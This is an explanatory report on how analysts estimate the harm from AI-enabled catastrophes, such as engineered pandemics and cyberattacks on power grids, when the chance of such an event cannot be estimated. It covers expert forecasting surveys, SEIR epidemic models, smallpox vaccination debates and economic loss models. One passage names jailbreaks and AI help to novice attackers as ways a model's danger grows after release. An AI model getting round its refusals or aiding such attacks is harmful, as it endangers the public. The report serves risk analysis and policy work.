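# Estimating the Severity of AI-Enabled Catastrophes When Their Likelihood Is Unknown

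## Why can harm be estimated when its likelihood cannot?

An AI-enabled catastrophe is a very large disaster that an artificial intelligence system helps someone cause or causes through its own actions. Analysts most often study pandemics that begin with an engineered virus and attacks on the computers that run a power grid. The severity of such an event is the harm it would do if it happened, measured in deaths, money or another unit. Its likelihood is its probability or yearly frequency. Epidemiologists and economists can estimate severity with methods they have tested on real disasters, but nobody has a comparable method for the likelihood of an AI-enabled attack. Even so, several AI laws and company safety policies already use a number of deaths or a sum of money as the threshold at which they apply.

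### Risk and hazard

The usual definition of risk in engineering comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. The analyst lists scenarios, meaning specified chains of events that end in harm, and gives each one a row with its description *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the whole table:

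R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the shorthand "probability times consequence" because a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same product as the certainty of one death, though the two situations are plainly different. They preferred to keep all the scenarios and plot them as a curve showing the probability of reaching or exceeding each level of damage. Quantitative risk analysts still compute both probability and consequence, as Paté-Cornell (2025) does in an account of the method.

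Without the probabilities, there is no curve to plot, and the table has only pairs of scenario and damage. Kaplan and Garrick called such a set of pairs a hazard. In their example, the ocean is a hazard to anybody, but crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat and a small one in the liner Queen Elizabeth. An estimate of how many people an engineered pandemic would kill describes a hazard in this sense, because it leaves out how likely the pandemic is.

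### Uncertainty with and without numbers

The economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction sixty years earlier in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. An insurer who has counted thousands of house fires faces risk in this sense, while a government that wonders whether somebody will use an AI model to build a virus faces uncertainty.

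Kaplan and Garrick would have expected more of the government. They treated probability as a degree of belief and used a lottery to set its scale. If a basket holds coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000, a person's confidence in drawing number 632 or lower is defined as a probability of 0.632. The same person can be equally confident about an event that will happen once or never, so that event can be given the same probability. To the objection that there is too little data to use probability, they replied that probability is the only thing one can use when data are scarce.

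Anyone can state a likelihood for an AI-enabled attack, but people dispute whether there is enough evidence to trust the number. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with the same information must arrive at the same probability, which is at least a reasonable hope for well-studied machinery. Analysts now use the term deep uncertainty for cases where that hope fails. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. All three conditions hold for AI-enabled attacks, since there is no accepted model of how attackers decide, no accepted rate of attempts, and no accepted way to weigh safety against the benefits of widely available AI.

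### Why severity is the easier half

For a single type of event, the average harm per year is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average harm per event. Severity is the harm per event. To estimate it, an analyst assumes that the event has begun and works forward, and from that point the harm depends mostly on causes that scientists can already analyze.

Once a virus is spreading between people, the number of deaths depends on how many others each patient infects, what share of patients die, how much immunity the population has, and how soon vaccines and distancing arrive, not on the motive behind the first infection. The 1918 influenza pandemic and Covid-19 are therefore evidence about a deliberate pandemic, though imperfect, because an attacker might choose traits that natural strains lack or release the virus in several cities at once. Similarly, a blackout spoils food,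 stops pumps and idles factories whether a storm or a hacker caused it, so economists can use the costs of past storm blackouts to estimate the harm from a cyberattack. A hacker might also wreck equipment that storms leave alone, or wait for the coldest week of the year. These differences widen the range of a severity estimate, but past disasters still give the analyst a starting point.

Analysts have much less to go on when estimating the likelihood of an attack. Decades of weather records give a usable rate for storms, which do not choose their targets. An attack requires somebody to want it, acquire the means and avoid arrest. Attackers who are blocked also try another route, so each new defence changes the pattern that analysts hoped to count. Biological attacks are also rare, and even a detailed model of lone attackers, such as the one in Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the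 Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), has to use an estimated rate for intent.

With AI, any such rate goes out of date, so a yearly rate that was right for 2024 would be a poor guide to 2027. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, pointed out that the danger from a model can grow after its release. A skilled new group may appear, someone may find a jailbreak (a technique that gets round the model's refusals), or new software built around the model may extend what it can do. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, count sparse or absent historical data among the field's unsolved problems, and add that researchers have done little to establish how far expert judgement can stand in for it.

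### Researchers who give probabilities anyway

Most published probabilities nonetheless rest on expert judgement. The most detailed survey of biological risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute recruited 46 experts in biosecurity and laboratory biology and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how likely this would be under thirteen assumptions about what AI models could do.

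The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median was 1.25%. It dropped to 0.4% when the experts also assumed that AI companies had safeguards against jailbreaks and that the law required DNA-synthesis firms to screen customers and orders. Most participants did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, so the condition for the 1.5% estimate was met before the survey was published.

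Individual forecasters disagreed widely in a follow-up survey. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for the probability of an accidental or deliberate outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. For an outbreak that kills exactly 100,000 people, those two probabilities imply five and 1,000 expected deaths a year.

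The same panel predicted the result of a laboratory trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus, some with only the internet and others with AI models as well. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete the three core tasks, but only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the group without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The virologists were the furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%. Models had matched virologists on a test sooner than experts expected, but the experts overestimated how much the models of summer 2025, which newer models have since surpassed, would help novices in the lab. After 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results, their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and their answers drew closer together. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, which may explain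 some of the agreement.

Broader surveys produce much larger numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which panellists answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing each other's answers and reasons. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each AI risk within their expertise, from a list of 24, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm for the five years to late 2030. The top level, catastrophic, included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. Assuming organisations and governments carried on with their existing practices, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and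 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the average fell to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, but was still at least 5% for every risk on the list.

An annual risk of 0.3% comes to about 1.5% over five years, far below 21%. Much of the gap comes from definitions. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would be a catastrophe in the MIT study but would not count in the biological surveys. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their percentages summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, that their panellists have no track record as forecasters, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers, and that disagreement was greatest over the catastrophic end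 of the scale. They also note that forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for a far stricter definition of catastrophe, around 800 million deaths.

Estimates of likelihood also depend on how fast AI progresses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 0.08% probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress was slow, and 1% if it was rapid. Arriving at a single probability therefore requires a forecast of AI progress as well.

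A decade without a large human-caused outbreak would do little to settle these differences, because it would be likely under both high and low estimates of the risk. If such outbreaks had a 1% chance of happening each year, the probability of a decade without one would be about 90%. If the yearly chance were 0.005%, that probability would be above 99.9%.

That is a large part of why many analysts doubt that such numbers are sound enough to base a decision on. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a quantitative score can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Robert Lempert, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) that tools built on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when uncertainty is deep. Caputo and colleagues want numbers wherever risk managers can produce them, but recommend working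 from scenarios when estimates have "unacceptably large error bars". The surveys are still useful because they can show what would raise the risk. In the follow-up survey, every group of forecasters put the risk higher if AI gave novices more help in the laboratory, and agreement on that direction is better evidence than any agreement on the level of risk. But a decision to delay a model, or to spend billions on defences, often depends on the level.

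### What a severity-only analysis contains

A severity-only analysis estimates the harm an event would cause without assigning the event a probability. It has to begin with a scenario specific enough to calculate from. If the scenario is a terrorist releasing a virus, for example, the analyst needs to specify how easily the virus spreads, what share of patients it kills, where it starts, how many people are immune and how the authorities respond.

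An analyst uses the scenario to estimate harm in a stated unit. Kaplan and Garrick allowed damage to have several dimensions, such as lives and property, which the analyst can keep separate. Adding them together requires a price for a life, which epidemiology cannot provide.

The estimate should come with a range, because the inputs are uncertain even after the analyst has assumed the event. The fuller version of Kaplan and Garrick's definition allows for this by giving the damage in each scenario its own probability distribution, separate from the uncertainty about how often the scenario occurs. An analyst can therefore assign probabilities to a vaccine's arrival date without assigning one to the release of the virus. Because a severity-only analysis omits the probability of the event itself, it does not capture the benefit of making the event less likely. A stockpile of vaccines lowers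 the estimated death toll, but screening DNA orders does not, however many attacks it would stop, because the analysis starts after the attack has succeeded.

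## How is the death toll of an engineered pandemic estimated?

Epidemiologists use the same models to estimate deaths from deliberate and natural pandemics. The death toll is the population multiplied by the share of people who ever become infected and by the share of infected people who die.

### The standard model

The usual starting point sorts a population of N people into four groups. Susceptible people (S) can catch the disease. Exposed people (E) have caught it but cannot yet pass it on, infectious people (I) can, and recovered people (R) no longer can. The recovered group also includes the dead, since they too have stopped spreading the disease. Epidemiologists call this an SEIR model, after the initials, and describe the daily flow between the groups with four equations:

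dS/dt = −β·S·I/N

dE/dt = β·S·I/N − σ·E

dI/dt = σ·E − γ·I

dR/dt = γ·I

Here β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everybody were susceptible. The average wait between catching the disease and becoming infectious is 1/σ days, and the average infectious period is 1/γ days. The epidemic eventually ends because S/N, the fraction of people who are still susceptible, falls as more people become immune, so an infectious person meets fewer people who can catch the disease.

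Multiplying infections per day by infectious days gives the basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, which is the number of people a typical case infects in a population without immunity. A virus that passes to 0.24 people a day for 10 days has an R0 of 2.4. If R0 is below 1, the outbreak dies out. If it is above 1, cases grow until the susceptible share of the population has fallen to 1/R0, when each case infects one other person. For an R0 of 2, that happens when half the population has caught the disease. Many people are still infectious then and go on infecting others, so the final total is well above half.

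The equations also give that final total. Dividing the first by the fourth removes time and leaves dS/dR = −R0·S/N. If almost everyone starts out susceptible, the solution is S = N·exp(−R0·R/N). At the end of the epidemic nobody is exposed or infectious, so everyone is either still susceptible or in the recovered group. Writing z for the share of the population ever infected gives the final-size equation:

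z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

The exponential term is an average person's chance of escaping infection throughout the epidemic. Because z appears on both sides of the equation, the analyst solves it by repeated substitution. With an R0 of 2, a guess of 0.75 for z gives 0.777, putting 0.777 back in gives 0.789, and further rounds settle at 0.797.

The lengths of the incubation and infectious periods do not appear separately in this equation, so a slow disease and a fast one with the same R0 infect the same number of people in the end. Speed matters because it limits the time to respond. *Planning for smallpox outbreaks* (Ferguson, Keeling and colleagues, 2003) explains that R0 determines how strict controls need to be, while R0 and the average gap between one infection and the next together determine how long authorities have to impose them. That gap is about three weeks for smallpox and 11 days for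 measles.

### From infections to deaths

The infection fatality ratio is the share of infected people who die from the disease. The case fatality ratio counts only diagnosed patients, so it is higher whenever mild infections go unrecorded.

Suppose a virus with an infection fatality ratio of 1% spreads through a world of 8.2 billion people who have no immunity and do nothing to avoid it. With an R0 of 1.5, it infects about 58% of them and kills about 48 million. An R0 of 2 gives 80% and 65 million deaths, and an R0 of 3 gives 94% and 77 million. The same calculation for fatality ratios ten times lower and ten times higher gives:

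| R0 | Share ever infected | Deaths at 0.1% fatality | Deaths at 1% fatality | Deaths at 10% fatality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 4.8 million | 48 million | 478 million |
| 2 | 80% | 6.5 million | 65 million | 653 million |
| 3 | 94% | 7.7 million | 77 million | 771 million |

Doubling R0 from 1.5 to 3 raises deaths by about 60%, whereas raising the fatality ratio tenfold raises them tenfold. The infected share cannot exceed 100%, so raising R0 above 3 can add very little to the toll. Fatality ratios vary far more, from well under 1% for seasonal influenza to around 30% for smallpox. For an engineered virus that has never caused an outbreak, the analyst has to choose a fatality ratio without patient data, and the toll depends more on that ratio than on any other property of the virus.

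R0 affects the death toll much more when it is close to 1. A pathogen with an R0 of 1.1 infects only 18% of the population, so at 1% fatality it kills about 14 million people, less than a third of the toll at 1.5. Few pandemic scenarios start with an R0 that low, but distancing and vaccination can bring the number of people each case infects into this range. Small differences in the response then produce large differences in deaths.

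### What the simple model leaves out

The final-size equation assumes a population that starts with no immunity, mixes at random, never changes its behaviour and receives no vaccine. Epidemiologists have relaxed these assumptions most thoroughly in studies of smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1979. They can use values measured in past outbreaks, and most people alive today have no protection against the disease.

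Prior immunity lowers the death toll because fewer people can catch the disease, and those who do meet fewer people they can infect. If a quarter of the population is immune to a virus with an R0 of 2, each early case infects 1.5 others instead of 2. The virus then infects 58% of the susceptible people, or 44% of the whole population, compared with 80% when nobody is immune. If 1% of infected people die, worldwide deaths drop from 65 million to 36 million.

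Very little of this protection remains for smallpox. In *Influence of Population Immunosuppression and Past Vaccination on Smallpox Reemergence*, MacIntyre, Costantino and colleagues (2018) modelled releases in New York, where routine vaccination continued until about 1970, and in Sydney, which never had it. They assumed that a vaccinated person's protection wanes by 1.41% a year. On day 50 of the outbreak, leftover immunity had lowered infection rates by about 15% in New York and 10% in Sydney. However, they also estimated that 19% of New Yorkers and 17% of Sydney's residents had weakened immune systems because of conditions such as cancer, HIV or organ transplants. Including these people raised infection rates by about 20% and 18%, which more than cancelled the benefit of past vaccination. They also pointed out that most models use a fatality ratio of 30%, although outbreaks in populations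 without immunity suggest 50% to 70%. Using the higher range would roughly double the estimated death toll in most smallpox studies.

Behaviour and vaccines can change the estimated death toll by a factor of thousands. *Smallpox outbreak scenarios and reactive intervention protocols* (Ko, Seo and colleagues, 2026) simulates an outbreak in South Korea that begins with 100 infected people and an R0 of about 6. Nobody recognises it for 28 days. The population then cuts its contacts by 60%, and three days later vaccination starts at 1,000 doses a day and climbs towards a million. The simulations averaged 36,600 cases and 5,345 deaths within a year. The final-size equation implies that without any response, almost all of the country's roughly 50 million people would catch the disease and about 15 million would die.

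The toll in the South Korean model also changed with the strength of the response. Deaths rose to 11,890 when people cut their contacts by only 50% and fell to 2,851 when they cut them by 70%. With the 50% cut, a slower increase in vaccination raised deaths to 34,255, and a faster one lowered them to 3,816. Ko and colleagues then raised and lowered each of six inputs by a quarter. The strength of distancing and the date authorities recognised the outbreak affected deaths most, while the share of contacts traced had almost no effect. The model leaves out the vaccine's side effects.

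Hospital capacity affects the fatality ratio, since patients who would have survived with treatment may die once the beds are full. MacIntyre, Costantino and Kunasekaran (2019), in *Health system capacity in Sydney, Australia*, compared hypothetical smallpox outbreaks with the city's roughly 20,000 hospital beds. If an outbreak began with 1,000 infections and the response started 30 days later, smallpox patients would need at most 26% of the beds. If it began with 10,000 infections, smallpox patients would fill every bed by day 36.

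The total number of cases in the Sydney study ranged from 528 to 285,400. Responding on day 30 instead of day 15 and isolating 50% of patients instead of 95% together raised the total about sixfold. Increasing the number of people infected at the outset from 100 to 10,000 raised it by a further factor of nearly 90. Records of natural outbreaks cannot supply that starting number, because it depends on the attack. It matters most in outbreaks that authorities bring under control. In an uncontrolled epidemic, the final-size equation gives almost the same toll whether 100 or 10,000 people are infected at the start.

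### Why smallpox models supported different vaccination plans

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the US government had to decide how it would respond to a release of smallpox. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) planned to isolate patients and vaccinate their contacts, and to vaccinate more widely only if that failed. Several research groups tested the plan with models and reached conflicting conclusions.

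*Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001), a CDC study, simulates an outbreak that starts with 100 infected people who each infect three others. If authorities isolated 25% of patients with a rash each day and vaccination cut transmission by a third, the outbreak would last about a year and cause about 4,200 cases, or roughly 1,300 deaths at 30% fatality. Starting the response on day 45 instead of day 30 tripled the cases to about 12,400. For simplicity, the model assumes an unlimited supply of susceptible people. This makes little difference to an outbreak of 4,200 cases, but it means the uncontrolled simulations can't be used to estimate a death toll, since one that starts with 1,000 infected people produces 77 trillion cases within a year.

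The CDC team used its result to size a vaccine stockpile. In past outbreaks, health workers had given a median of 2,155 vaccinations per case, which comes to about 9 million doses for 4,200 cases. Allowing for uncertainty and waste, the team judged that 40 million doses would be adequate. The team did not examine vaccinating the whole population in advance, partly because nobody knew how probable an attack was.

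Edward Kaplan, a Yale operations researcher, argued with two colleagues in 2002 for vaccinating everyone in a city at once after a smallpox attack. According to CIDRAP News' *Study says mass vaccination far better than targeted response in smallpox attack* (2002), their model began with 1,000 infected people who each infected three others, and vaccination started five days after the attack. Mass vaccination led to 560 deaths, vaccinating only the contacts whom patients named led to 110,000, and switching from contacts to everyone after 28 days led to 4,680. Tracing failed in the model because the vaccine had to reach people within three days of exposure, and each round of new cases added to the queue of contacts, so vaccinators fell further behind.

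Much of the disagreement was over when smallpox patients are infectious. Kaplan's group placed all transmission in a stage of about three days before the rash appears. On that assumption, isolating patients once they have a rash prevents no infections. Martin Meltzer of the CDC objected that patients had historically caused less than 20% of their infections in the first three days. Ferguson and colleagues later reported an estimate, from a well-documented African outbreak, that transmission before the rash contributed only 0.16 to an R0 of 6.9. *Smallpox Models as Policy Tools* describes how modellers had drawn different assumptions from the same medical review, which put the start of peak infectiousness one day before the rash.

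*Contingency planning for a deliberate release of smallpox in Great Britain* (House, Hall and colleagues, 2010) used a value closer to the historical one, and its inputs show how much the outcome depends on that value. It set R0 at 5 and assumed that a patient causes 10% of those infections before the rash. Isolating 90% of patients when the rash appears then cuts the number of people each case infects from 5 to about 1, even without vaccination. Vaccinating contacts and people in the surrounding area is then enough to end the outbreak.

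Researchers also disagreed about how people mix. Elizabeth Halloran, Ira Longini and their colleagues simulated a community of 2,000 people with households, schools and play groups. Tracing led to only about twice as many deaths as mass vaccination, whereas Kaplan's model had put the ratio near 200. Halloran's group thought the realistic contact pattern explained the difference, since infected people soon run out of new contacts when they keep meeting the same relatives and classmates.

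Kaplan (2026), in *Vaccination Policy in the Large and in the Small(pox!)*, attributes most of the gap between the models to population size. His random-mixing model gave similar results when he used Halloran's inputs. When vaccination started after the 15th case, Halloran's model had 9.4 deaths per 1,000 people with mass vaccination and 19.6 with tracing, and Kaplan's had 6.4 and 12.0. Tracing can only proceed as new patients appear, so its death toll grows with the size of the city. Mass vaccination takes about ten days whatever the city's size, and its toll depends on how many people caught the virus at the start. Tracing can therefore lead to twice as many deaths as mass vaccination in a small community and 200 times as many in a city of 10 million. However, with matching inputs, 0.6% of the population died in Kaplan's model and 6% died in a third model, which Joshua Epstein and colleagues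 at the Brookings Institution built for a population of 800.

Some of the studies could not have found one plan much better than another. Samuel Bozzette and colleagues assumed that each case infects an average of 0.1 people after contact tracing, regardless of the size of the attack or the number of vaccinators. Kaplan calculated that under that assumption, even a perfect response could reduce deaths by no more than 10%. "It is dangerous to evaluate a policy by assuming it works," he wrote. Ferguson and colleagues made the same criticism of Bozzette's model and Meltzer's.

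The vaccine also kills a few people, and the studies differed over how many. Kaplan assumed at most one death per million vaccinations, or 10 in a city of 10 million. House and colleagues used 10 per million, which implies about 400 deaths if Britain vaccinated the 40 million people who could safely receive the vaccine. That could exceed the deaths from a small outbreak that local measures were already containing, which helps explain why House and colleagues preferred to vaccinate around known cases. A working group advising the US health department found that mass vaccination would slightly reduce deaths from smallpox, but weighed this against severe illness and death from the vaccine (Medical Xpress, 2006).

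Whether to vaccinate before an attack, by contrast, depends on how likely an attack is. According to Science News' *Vaccine for All?*, the committee that advised the CDC against mass vaccination was told to assume that the risk of an attack was low. One member, Margaret Rennels, said the committee might well have recommended something else if it had been told to expect an attack.

For smallpox as it behaved historically, the better estimates of infectiousness favour the CDC's approach. Ferguson and colleagues report that with these values, isolation and vaccination around known cases are nearly always the best option, and never much worse than mass vaccination, provided health services can carry them out. Kaplan replied that unnecessary mass vaccination would cause few deaths, while a failure of tracing might cause a great many. Ferguson and colleagues accept that a plan which is slightly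 worse in most scenarios may be preferable if it also works in the worst ones. With a new virus, planners would have no historical record of when patients become infectious, and would have to choose a plan while the first cases were still appearing.

### A fictional AI-enabled pandemic

One of the most detailed severity calculations for an AI-enabled attack comes from an exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security nonprofit, ran at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The exercise's report, *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025), describes a fictional extremist group that uses AI tools to engineer a virus. By the time a vaccine is available, the virus has infected about 857 million people and killed 60 million.

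The epidemic model is an extended version of SEIR, run separately for each of six world regions. The R0 of 2.4 comes from outbreaks of a related respiratory virus in 2022, and the 40% cut in transmission after 30 days is based on measures against Covid-19. The severity of the disease is an assumption. In the scenario, 10% of infected people develop paralysis and need a ventilator. Those who get one have a 95% chance of survival, and those who don't all die.

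The shortage of ventilators accounts for most of the deaths. The model assumes about 658,000 machines worldwide, and each patient needs one for 28 days. Over 400 days the machines could treat at most 9.4 million patients, but about 86 million infections are severe enough to require a ventilator. With ventilators for all the severe patients who sought treatment, about 1.5% of infected people would die, or 12 million out of 857 million. In the scenario, 7% die by the end, and that share would rise as people who were still ill either recovered or died.

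The 60 million figure also includes only deaths before vaccination begins, when the scenario ends and just 11% of the world's population has caught the virus. After the 40% cut, each case infects about 1.44 others in a fully susceptible population, so the final-size equation gives an eventual total of about 54% of people infected, or more than 4 billion. Vaccinating 1% of the world would take 20 days at the model's rate of 4 million doses a day, so the toll would probably have kept climbing for a long time.

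Severance and colleagues judged the attack plausible, as did the exercise's participants, but the model does not estimate its probability, so the exercise is not a forecast. Another exercise from NTI, about a state-sponsored attack on livestock that spreads to humans, ended with 2.2 billion cases and 120 million deaths. Its toll is twice as high because its designers imagined a different event, and the difference does not indicate which event is more likely.

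### Putting deaths into money

Comparing a pandemic with a blackout, or with the cost of preventing either, usually means expressing deaths in money. Economists do this with the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, or the extra wages they accept for small increases. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. US federal agencies use figures of roughly that size.

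At $10 million per death, the 65 million deaths from a virus with an R0 of 2 and a fatality ratio of 1% come to $650 trillion, more than five times what the world economy produces in a year. This applies the method far beyond its evidence. People who would pay $100 to avoid a tiny risk of death could not pay 100,000 times as much to avoid certain death, and the $10 million figure reflects American incomes. Average income worldwide is roughly a sixth of the American level, and if the value of a statistical life falls in proportion, the same deaths come to about $110 trillion, close to one year of world output. But scaling by income counts a poor person's death as a smaller loss than a rich person's, which many people would reject.

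A pandemic also reduces economic output, because people fall ill, stay at home or close their businesses. Economists estimate the loss by comparing actual output with the output they had expected. Covid-19 killed an estimated 7 million people and cost the world economy more than $12 trillion, according to FP Analytics' *Fighting ‘Smart’ Pandemics* (2024). Those deaths would add about $12 trillion at the income-adjusted value and $70 trillion at the American one, so the total could be $24 trillion or $82 trillion for the same number of deaths, depending on which value is used.

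Lost output does not rise and fall with deaths. Ferguson and colleagues noted that the economic cost of SARS, which spread in 2003, was far out of proportion to the number of people infected. Distancing can reduce deaths while increasing lost output by closing businesses. Part of the loss also overlaps with the value of a statistical life, which already reflects the income people would have earned and spent on themselves. Adding the lost lifetime earnings of the dead to that value therefore counts some of the same harm twice.

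## How are the losses from an attack on infrastructure estimated?

Blackouts and failed payment systems can kill people, but most of the harm that analysts can measure is economic, so they usually state the severity of an attack on infrastructure in money. They estimate what equipment the attack would disable, how long service would be interrupted, how much customers would lose directly, and how much firms elsewhere that trade with those customers would lose as a result. Each estimate depends on the one before it, so an error at the start carries through to the final figure.

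### From damaged equipment to undelivered power

Grid operators keep enough spare capacity to cover the sudden loss of a large plant, so an attack can shut down a plant without cutting off anyone's power. In July 2026 Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks*. A shutdown like that causes a blackout only if the remaining plants and power lines cannot replace the lost supply.

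Once the damage exceeds the spare capacity, the outage can spread far beyond the equipment that failed. *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a fictional cyberattack that damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States. That is about 7% of the region's 676 large generators, yet 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC lose power. The grid becomes unstable, and the owners of undamaged generators keep them switched off until they know what went wrong.

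Specialists disagree about this first link. Carnegie Mellon University's *Securing the Grid* describes a survey of 18 grid-security experts in which researchers traced disputes over which threats matter most to inconsistencies in how analysts model the attacks.

The next step is to multiply the missing power in megawatts by the hours without it, which gives the undelivered energy in megawatt-hours. Power usually returns in stages, which lowers the total. If 4,000 megawatts of lost supply came back at a steady rate over 72 hours, customers would miss half as much energy as if it all came back at the end. In the mildest version of the Lloyd's scenario, it takes two weeks to restore power to 90% of the region, but the total time without power is equivalent to the whole region being dark for 3.78 days.

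### The value of lost load

Economists estimate the cost of undelivered electricity using the value of lost load, which is customers' average loss per unit they do not receive. It is far higher than the price of electricity, because a factory that saves $60 by not using a megawatt-hour may lose thousands of dollars of production. The quickest way to estimate it is to divide economic output by electricity use. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion of output a year and uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours, which gives about $7,500 per megawatt-hour. Economists also ask customers what they would pay to avoid an outage, and add up the costs of past blackouts.

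The value varies with the customer. Lloyd's cites studies that put it between $10,000 and $50,000 per megawatt-hour for industry, and notes that commercial customers such as shops are willing to pay about twice as much as industry to avoid an outage. Households lose the least per megawatt-hour.

Suppose an attack cuts off 4 gigawatts of demand for 72 hours:

4,000 MW × 72 h = 288,000 MWh

For the same outage, the direct loss is about $2.9 billion if lost load is valued at $10,000 per megawatt-hour, $1.4 billion at $5,000, and $14 billion at $50,000. The tenfold range comes entirely from the value of lost load.

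A single value of lost load also treats every hour of an outage alike. Lloyd's cites an estimate that ordinary power interruptions cost the United States about $96 billion a year, 67% of it from interruptions of five minutes or less. A brief loss of power can ruin a production run, so the first minutes may cost far more per megawatt-hour than the second day. But a long blackout causes other harms, as water pumps stop, pharmacies close and backup generators run out of fuel. Values drawn from short interruptions are therefore a poor guide to the losses from a blackout lasting weeks, and they usually leave out deaths.

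### How losses spread to other firms

A car factory that still has electricity may have to close if a blackout shuts down its supplier. Economists trace these effects with input-output models, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s from tables of what each industry buys from the others.

Take an economy with two sectors, electricity and manufacturing. Each dollar of manufactured goods requires 10 cents of electricity, and each dollar of electricity requires 20 cents of manufactured goods. If x is a sector's total output and d is the amount households buy from it, then:

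x(electricity) = 0.1·x(manufacturing) + d(electricity)

x(manufacturing) = 0.2·x(electricity) + d(manufacturing)

If households buy $50 billion of electricity and $480 billion of manufactured goods, the electricity sector must produce $100 billion and the manufacturing sector $500 billion, because some output is used up in production. If households then cut their spending on goods by $49 billion, manufacturing output drops by $50 billion and electricity output by $5 billion. The same method works for hundreds of sectors. Total output x satisfies x = Ax + d, where d is household purchases and the matrix A lists how much each sector needs from every sector per dollar of its own output, so x = (I − A)⁻¹d.

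A blackout reduces the supply of electricity, not the demand for it. Suppose the power sector can deliver only $80 billion of electricity instead of $100 billion, and manufacturers need as much power per unit of goods as before. If households and manufacturers each get a fifth less power, factories make a fifth fewer goods, and total household purchases fall from $530 billion to $424 billion. If households bear the whole shortage, factories keep running and purchases fall only to $514 billion. The same shortage therefore costs $106 billion or $16 billion, depending on which customers the grid operator disconnects.

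Yacov Haimes and Joost Santos, engineers at the University of Virginia, developed a version of Leontief's model that measures inoperability, the share of its normal output that a sector fails to produce. Writing q for inoperability and c for the initial loss of demand as a share of normal output, the two-sector example becomes:

q(electricity) = 0.5·q(manufacturing) + c(electricity)

q(manufacturing) = 0.04·q(electricity) + c(manufacturing)

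The 0.5 is the share of all electricity that manufacturers buy, and the 0.04 is the share of manufactured goods that power companies buy. The $49 billion fall in demand for goods, 9.8% of manufacturing output, leaves manufacturing 10% inoperable and electricity 5% inoperable. These are the same losses as before, expressed as percentages so that analysts can compare sectors of different sizes. A later version gives each sector a recovery rate. A sector whose inoperability starts at 20% and halves every ten days loses about 2.9 days of normal output in total.

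The model can badly understate the harm from a blackout. If the electricity sector loses 20% of its output, the model estimates that manufacturing becomes only 0.8% inoperable, because the equations include the goods that power companies stop buying but leave out the factories that have no power. Analysts can replace the trade figures with estimates of how much each sector physically depends on another, but national accounts do not contain that information.

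Input-output models also assume that firms never adapt, whereas computable general-equilibrium models let prices change and firms switch between inputs. In a common version, if electricity makes up 10% of a manufacturer's costs, a 20% cut in power reduces output by 2.2%. In the two-sector economy, that is a loss of $11 billion of goods instead of $100 billion. In a 2007 study of a total blackout in Los Angeles, Adam Rose, Gbadebo Oladosu and Shu-Yi Liao estimated that customers could reduce the shock to their businesses by as much as 86%, through measures such as using backup generators and making up lost production later.

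Fixed coefficients are more accurate for the first hours of a blackout, when a factory without a generator has no power. General-equilibrium models are more accurate for the following months, because firms have had time to find new suppliers. For a blackout of several days, an analyst can use fixed coefficients for a rough upper estimate of the loss to business and a general-equilibrium model for a rough lower one.

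### The Lloyd's scenarios

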